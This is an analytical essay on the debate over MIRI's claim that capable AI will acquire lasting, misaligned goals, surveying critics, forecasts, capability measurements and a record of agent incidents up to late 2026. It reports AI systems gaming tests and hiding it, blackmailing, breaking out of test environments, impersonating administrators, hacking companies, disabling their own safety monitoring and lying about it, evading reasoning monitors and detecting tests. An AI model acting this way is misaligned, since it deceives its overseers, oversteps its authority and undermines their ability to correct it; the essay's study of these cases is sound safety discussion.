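Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post responding to the book, makes a more basic objection. It argues that a computer follows simple instructions, and that although the results can be too complex for anyone to predict, complexity is not evidence of desire. If an AI seems to pursue goals, that is "a property of its training". One reader replied by asking whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computing, and another suggested that following instructions at a low level might amount to agency at a higher one. Soares, however,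 makes no claim about desire and would agree that the goal pursuit comes from training. The post is more useful as a warning about language, because after several chapters about what an AI wants, readers can easily forget that the word was introduced to describe behaviour.

### A change of mind

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, once held a view familiar to many critics of MIRI. He thought that language models mostly simulate the people who wrote their training text, that reinforcement learning was what made them dangerous, and that developers could therefore build superhuman research assistants safely by using only a little of it. He later decided that he had not taken the word "superhuman" seriously, because research at that level keeps running into new obstacles, and an AI has to choose actions for their consequences to get past them. He thought present models were safe because they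 did not choose actions this way, but that for the same reason they could not yet do the research.

He also stopped treating the amount of reinforcement learning as a measure of the danger. If a system can do the research, it must pursue goals to some extent, however its developers trained it.

In the discussion that followed, someone asked Gillen to distinguish a system with one fixed goal in every context from a system that can pursue whatever goal the context supplies, since high capability seemed to imply only the second. Gillen mostly agreed, but thought the second kind was unstable. A person who ignored free money every Tuesday would be annoyed about it on Wednesday and try to change, and he expected a capable researcher with long-term goals to remove its inconsistencies similarly. The example works because the person still wants money on Wednesday. An AI that drops its goal after each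 job would have no reason to fix such inconsistencies, unless training had already given it a lasting goal. In explaining his change of mind, Gillen makes a good case that research requires goals within the research, but his inference that the system would also have goals that outlast it is much more speculative.

### The record since 2021

In 2021, Yudkowsky suspected that "Stack More Layers", his name for scaling up GPT-style models and changing little else, would not reach general AI, partly because nobody could make GPT-3 search more deeply by turning up a setting, as one could with the game-playing program MuZero. He repeated this doubt in a later conversation with the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Developers have since scaled the models enormously, but they have also added reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, and the resulting models can spend more computation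 on harder problems. Nobody has therefore run a clean test of his prediction. He can argue that the missing ingredient turned out to matter, though critics can reply that it was added to the same kind of network, when he had expected something that looked quite different.

In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives two early signs that the added training made models more driven. OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on programming tasks by supplying the answers the tests expected, and users reported that it hid the cheating in other files. In both cases, the model got past an obstacle in a way nobody had asked for. Both cases also fit the narrower explanation that training had rewarded passing tests, and neither involved a goal that clearly continued after the task.

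Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, tried to turn the dispute into a forecast in 2023. He gave 70% odds that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels that judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If so, he gave 85% odds that AIs about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it, with most of the agency coming from the scaffold. He admitted he didn't know how to define "tool-like" in terms Soares would accept, and one commenter replied that this definition was almost the whole disagreement. The deadline passed without an agreed test, and even a brilliant machine-written novel would have settled only the first prediction, about skill.

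Researchers have much better measurements of skill at long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled human an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's mostly software tasks, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months.

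Yudkowsky and Soares take longer tasks as a sign of more initiative, so they see this as the trend they warned about. Christiano's side can point out that the user still sets the target. A longer horizon doesn't settle the disagreement, because a model can reach it in more than one way. In the illustration above, a system would finish half its jobs if it repaired about 86% of the obstacles, or if it repaired none but met obstacles at only 0.7% of steps. Only progress in repairing obstacles supports Soares's account, and even that wouldn't show what the system does when somebody tries to stop it.

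Mathematics is an awkward test of the argument because Yudkowsky made an exception for it in advance. He pictured a theorem prover that need not be an agent and would combine a vast memory for shallow patterns with an outer program that directed the search. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The same week Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem with a counterexample (the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras described the result in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*). Proof-checking software confirmed the main result in both cases.

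MIRI's defenders can say that mathematics is the one field where they never insisted on goals. Their critics can answer that Claude is a chatbot and coding agent, not the specialised prover Yudkowsky pictured, and that its mathematical work here is deep by any ordinary standard. Yudkowsky had also told Ngo that human mathematics is very much about goals, since people prove smaller results in order to reach larger ones. An AI that does the same pursues goals within the proof. But the task ends when the proof checks, so success is poor evidence about whether the AI has goals beyond it.

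It is harder for MIRI to explain why these systems exist without having caused the catastrophe. In 2021 Soares summarised Yudkowsky as fairly confident that humanity would not move slowly through a "half-capable" period, between shallow pattern-memorisers and frightening, laser-like planners. Yudkowsky answered that such a period was "allowed". In a note added that November, he said he would be very pleasantly surprised if people spent five years with AI that could dramatically raise world output and was being used to do so. Agents that can finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day look much like the start of a half-capable period, but it has not lasted long, since the horizon was still about an hour in March 2025.

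## What good behaviour in chatbots shows about stronger systems

Millions of people use chatbots every day, and most of the answers are polite and useful. This could reassure even someone who accepts that skilled AI will pursue goals. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is weak evidence about how stronger systems will behave, mainly because of how they expect training to produce goals.

### Birth control and ice cream

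In his 2023 post on long tasks, Soares also claimed that an AI may not pursue the goal its developers trained it to pursue. Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour during training, so the AI may acquire a goal other than the intended one. Similarly, natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it did this largely by giving humans a desire for sex and a fondness for children. Those traits worked well for producing descendants until birth control let people have sex without conceiving.

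Chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same argument using the human taste for ice cream and a fictional company that trains an AI called Mink. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict" and almost certainly unlike ours, however developers train it.

Yudkowsky has since said that he expects an AI to get parts of the intended goal roughly right in situations like those in training, but to rate highest outcomes that are very different from what its developers want. Suppose developers want outcomes that score well on a measure U, and the AI acquires a slightly different measure, V. The two agree on nearly everything in the training data. A weak AI can reach only outcomes like those in the data, so it looks well behaved. A stronger AI can choose among far more outcomes, and it picks the one where V is highest,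 even if U is very low there.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published by their AI company Mechanize, object that evolution is the wrong comparison. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure developers use to train a model, directly adjusts every number in the network. Barnett et al. think it is much more like learning within one lifetime, which also changes the connections that produce behaviour. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

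This difference makes human evolution a poor guide to how far an AI's goals will stray. But the example of lending is less reassuring than it seems, because upbringing works on a brain that already has social instincts, and people who condemned interest have often drawn up contracts that paid it under another name.

In reply to similar criticism, Rob Bensinger of MIRI said that evolution was only ever an illustration. His version of the argument without evolution starts from the claim that selecting for success produces a mind with many internal drives, whose combined effect in training happens to be success. He sees signs of such drives in present models, and thinks developers cover up the symptoms without understanding the causes, so a model may, for instance, behave well until a user switches to Portuguese.

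Rohin Shah had raised a simpler doubt with Yudkowsky in November 2021. Shah agreed that consequentialist reasoning was a major danger, but only if it was aimed at a bad goal, and he thought there was a fair chance it would be aimed well enough without much special effort. He drafted a summary in which Yudkowsky predicted catastrophe "unless we find a way to constrain the goals" of the AI's plans. Yudkowsky rejected that wording because it ruled out other solutions, and would say only that people should expect catastrophe by default. They were therefore disagreeing about odds, which are very hard to estimate from one evolved species.

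### Knowing and caring

MIRI staff say they always expected capable models to give answers that people approve of, since a system that understands the world will also understand what people approve of. An atheist can similarly pass an exam in Catholic doctrine without believing it. MIRI staff doubt that this knowledge makes an AI act well when something else would serve its goals better.

The book's online resources therefore call language models "noisy sources of evidence" about their own motives. Developers trained them to imitate humans and then to seem friendly, so an AI's claim to be friendly is weak evidence that it is. Barnett and colleagues answer that this reasoning could discredit any behaviour. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

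The comparison would be closer if the office had spent months rewarding the coworker for bringing cookies. In terms of probability, a piece of behaviour changes the odds by a simple rule:

new odds of good goals = old odds × P(behaviour | good goals) / P(behaviour | other goals)

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI with good goals answers politely 99% of the time, and one that has only learned to win approval does so 97% of the time. A polite answer then multiplies the odds that an AI is the first kind by about 1.02. A million more polite answers add much less than a million times that evidence, because the same trained habit produces them all. If the first kind would finish an unwatched job honestly 95% of the time and the second only 50%, seeing one such job done honestly multiplies the odds by 1.9.

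This supports MIRI on chat, but it also means that good behaviour can be strong evidence in the right setting. Yudkowsky and Soares readily count bad behaviour as evidence. Their resources list six kinds, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and chatbots feeding users' delusions, and present them as just what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is rare and recognisably human. One reader answered that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too, which is fair but drops the claim that the drives are alien. Failures may deserve extra weight because they can occur despite training against them. But if chat is too noisy to show that a model has good motives, it is also weak evidence that a model has strange ones.

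### The case for optimism

In late 2025 an alignment researcher argued that developers were already getting models to do what they intended, and that their existing tools would probably be enough. Developers had applied more and more reinforcement learning, which according to the older arguments would produce ruthless optimisers, but the models had only become better at following intentions. The researcher discussed a test in which a trading agent made an illegal insider trade and hid it from its managers. The set-up could be read as a hint that the managers wanted the profit and preferred not to know. When the instructions clearly forbade insider trading, the model stopped.

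The researcher also cited an experiment by Cundy and Gleave, who trained a detector to recognise lying from a model's internal activity and then rewarded the model for avoiding detection. Lies fell from 25% to 5%, and the model did not learn to fool the detector. The researcher added that current models are also bad at hiding plans in their written reasoning, and that nobody had found takeover plans there.

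The philosopher William MacAskill is more worried than that, and puts the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 1% to 10%. He was disappointed by the book, partly because it passes over the period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. He argues that people could use vast amounts of AI labour in that period to align the next, slightly stronger model, and then use both models to align the one after.

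Bensinger at first thought MacAskill was urging governments not to act. MacAskill denied this and said the option of slowing AI down would be extremely valuable. They still disagree, mostly about how confident to be that alignment work will fall short. Bensinger said that MIRI regards present alignment work as relevant but insufficient. MacAskill asked how anyone could be sure enough that it would stay insufficient, even with AI help and extra time, to conclude that only a global halt would make a difference.

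### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that engineers can test their ideas only before an AI is able to kill everyone, but the ideas have to work on the first try once it is able to. If an AI behaves well when misbehaviour would fail, that does not show how it would behave if misbehaviour could succeed.

Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between AIs that people can easily switch off and AIs that could take over the world. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but cannot take over the world. They expect AIs to spend time in this middle range, where people can notice problems and correct them. They point out that OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and fixing what went wrong. Shah similarly expected AI's shallow tricks to deepen gradually, whereas he thought Yudkowsky expected a more sudden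 change.

The middle range may be short. In MIRI's example, Go programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Bensinger also denies that gradual progress helps much, and compares it to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. The comparison holds only if people learn nothing useful during that gradual progress, which is the point in dispute.

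Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, has a better argument for worrying about a gradual rise. He told the optimistic researcher that a misaligned model could be dangerous without being able to take over the world if people use it to design its successor. It could align the successor to itself and leave the takeover to later models. He added that capabilities grow exponentially, so the gap between each model and the successor it supervises keeps widening. Another commenter objected that this depends on how capabilities are measured. On Elo-style ratings, which measure how often one model beats another, progress looks linear and the gaps stay about the same size.

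### Whether present models are evidence at all

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023) is the most sceptical about learning from chatbots. It agrees with the optimists that language models are safe, even at a thousand times the scale, but argues that this is because they lack the human ability to plot quietly towards a goal. In its view, the same lack would keep them from making "stellar scientific discoveries" or inventing new fields. Removing this limit so that they could do such work would also make them dangerous, and a small design change that nobody thought important might be enough to remove it.

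One commenter replied that a model might plan in written language that people can read, and so become very useful without being able to scheme in secret. The post's author conceded that the title may have been overstated.

Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) treats present models as good evidence about some dangers but weak evidence about others. He considers most present models "pretty well aligned". In early 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that training on prediction alone would lead to catastrophe, and he has since cut this to 1–5% because larger models have remained predictors. He also gave a 10–15% chance that reinforcement learning would bring out a bad character already latent in the model. Developers have encountered this problem, but only in forms they could easily detect, such as blackmail that the model explains in its written reasoning.

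He gave his largest figure, 20–25%, to long-horizon training, which in 2025 he thought developers had barely begun. He argues that companies will want an AI that can run a business for years, and that training for this rewards gathering resources and keeping power. Enough of this training should produce an agent with lasting goals. Most such agents would pretend to share their developers' goals to keep their own, and training on results alone would then no longer correct them.

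The optimistic researcher agreed that most mathematically possible agents would pretend, but denied that developers choose from among all of them. The researcher argued that developers start with a model trained on a lot of human text and can teach it early on to accept correction. Hubinger thought this might well work, but worried that a model would have to seek power to score highly in such training.

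Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that any AI capable of impressive feats must have some way of finding the actions that achieve them. He knows of two that work, consequentialism and copying what skilled humans do. He expects consequentialism to make an AI ruthless unless programmers find a way to prevent it. He thinks language models get nearly all their ability from copying, and that this is why they are mild. But he doesn't think copying can produce superintelligence. He says that if people sealed millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, the models would not develop new sciences as humanity did unless something in the box selected ideas by their consequences.

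A commenter asked whether a model might also copy the way humans invent things, including their social instincts. Byrnes thinks models imitate what a person knows much better than how a person learns. This is probably the weakest point in his argument, because he has to predict what imitation plus reinforcement learning cannot do.

*AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The result doesn't strictly refute either post, because a human took part and proving a famous conjecture isn't the same as founding a science. But it suggests that the limit on language models is much higher than either post led readers to expect. If ability and danger have the same limit, models this capable should be close to the dangerous kind, and their behaviour should now be relevant evidence. If these models are still far from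 dangerous, ability and danger are less closely tied than both posts claim.

### What would count against MIRI's view

Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares fit every new observation to their theory after the fact. Yudkowsky had answered a similar complaint in 2021, when Ngo asked him for new predictions. He said that consequentialism was more like calculus than like Newton's theory of gravity. Nobody expects to discover a planet with calculus, only to check whether the planets move in a way that it describes. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the concept made sense. He compared Yudkowsky's deriving a prediction from it to the investor George Soros deriving one from his theory of reflexivity, because an outsider couldn't tell whether the concept was precise enough to predict anything.

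The comparison with calculus is a reasonable defence, but someone still has to explain how to recognise an AI that fits the concept. The most useful evidence would come from agents that work for weeks with money and access to real systems, on jobs where resisting an order to stop would help them finish. Each time such an agent stopped when told to, in a situation unlike its training and with no sign that it suspected a test, MIRI's view should lose credibility. Yudkowsky and Soares could still say that a superintelligence would behave differently, and they might be right, but they would then be relying on theory alone. A review in Lawfare already expresses doubt that they can settle how hard alignment is.

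### When the chatbots became agents

Readers of the optimistic post disagreed about whether the models they used lied to them. One had asked for quotations from a long PDF and received invented ones that looked like what he wanted. Another hardly recognised the problem. A third suggested that their experiences differed because models behave differently as coding agents than in chat.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted by another reader, reports that the model gamed impossible coding tasks 35% of the time, even though the prompt told it not to write answers to fit the tests and to say so if a task could not be done. This is a small case of what Soares predicted. The user wanted working code, but the model aimed at passing tests, which had usually coincided with working code in training. The result isn't evidence of a goal that outlasts the task.

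The incidents of 2026 were much more serious. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on their tasks. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes how they imitated an administrator's username by swapping one Latin letter for a nearly identical Cyrillic one. In a security test by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities to manipulate people. By July, according to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents were hacking other companies, including the AI company Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack, discusses it in Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra* (2026).

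Moody objects that the word "rogue" misleadingly compares the agents to people. Most of what the agents did can be explained as using forbidden means to pursue the task, but some details are harder to explain that way. Yudkowsky and colleagues, drawing on Patel's account, write that groups of agents sought resources, investigated their own mortality, chose leaders and sacrificed themselves. Aims shared across many agents would be closer to the lasting goals MIRI predicts, although self-sacrifice fits poorly with a simple drive to survive.

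Anthropic's cases look more like confusion about what was real. Claude gave Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted 20 incomplete visa forms on a government website, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Anthropic responded by cutting its internal tests off from the live internet.

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Days later, OpenAI described two more, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). The agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this could be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Over-persistence would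 explain removing an obstacle. The false denial is more worrying because it makes the agent harder to correct, whether or not it had any aim beyond the job.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in alignment tests. Reuters, citing the WSJ, reported that the model had shown more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Both problems are as consistent with a model that is too eager to complete its tasks as with one that is secretly pursuing its own goals.

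Its successor did better in some ways. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces, but in two tests the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, that had blocked their work. The system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), adds that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Neither result shows what goals the model has, but good test scores are weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere if it can detect that it is being tested.

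### What the participants say now

Yudkowsky and Soares have not softened their position. In September 2026 Yudkowsky and colleagues marked the book's first anniversary by recounting the year's incidents and giving away a thousand copies, because "we need all hands on deck". Hubinger, who thinks much better of present models, wrote the same month that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, a remark that wennerberg (2026) quotes in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*

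In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil and Kokotajlo were still arguing in late November about how much it matters that current AIs are nice. Christiano told Soares in 2023 that models were getting better at long tasks without showing the worrying kind of wants. He now expects better grading and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).
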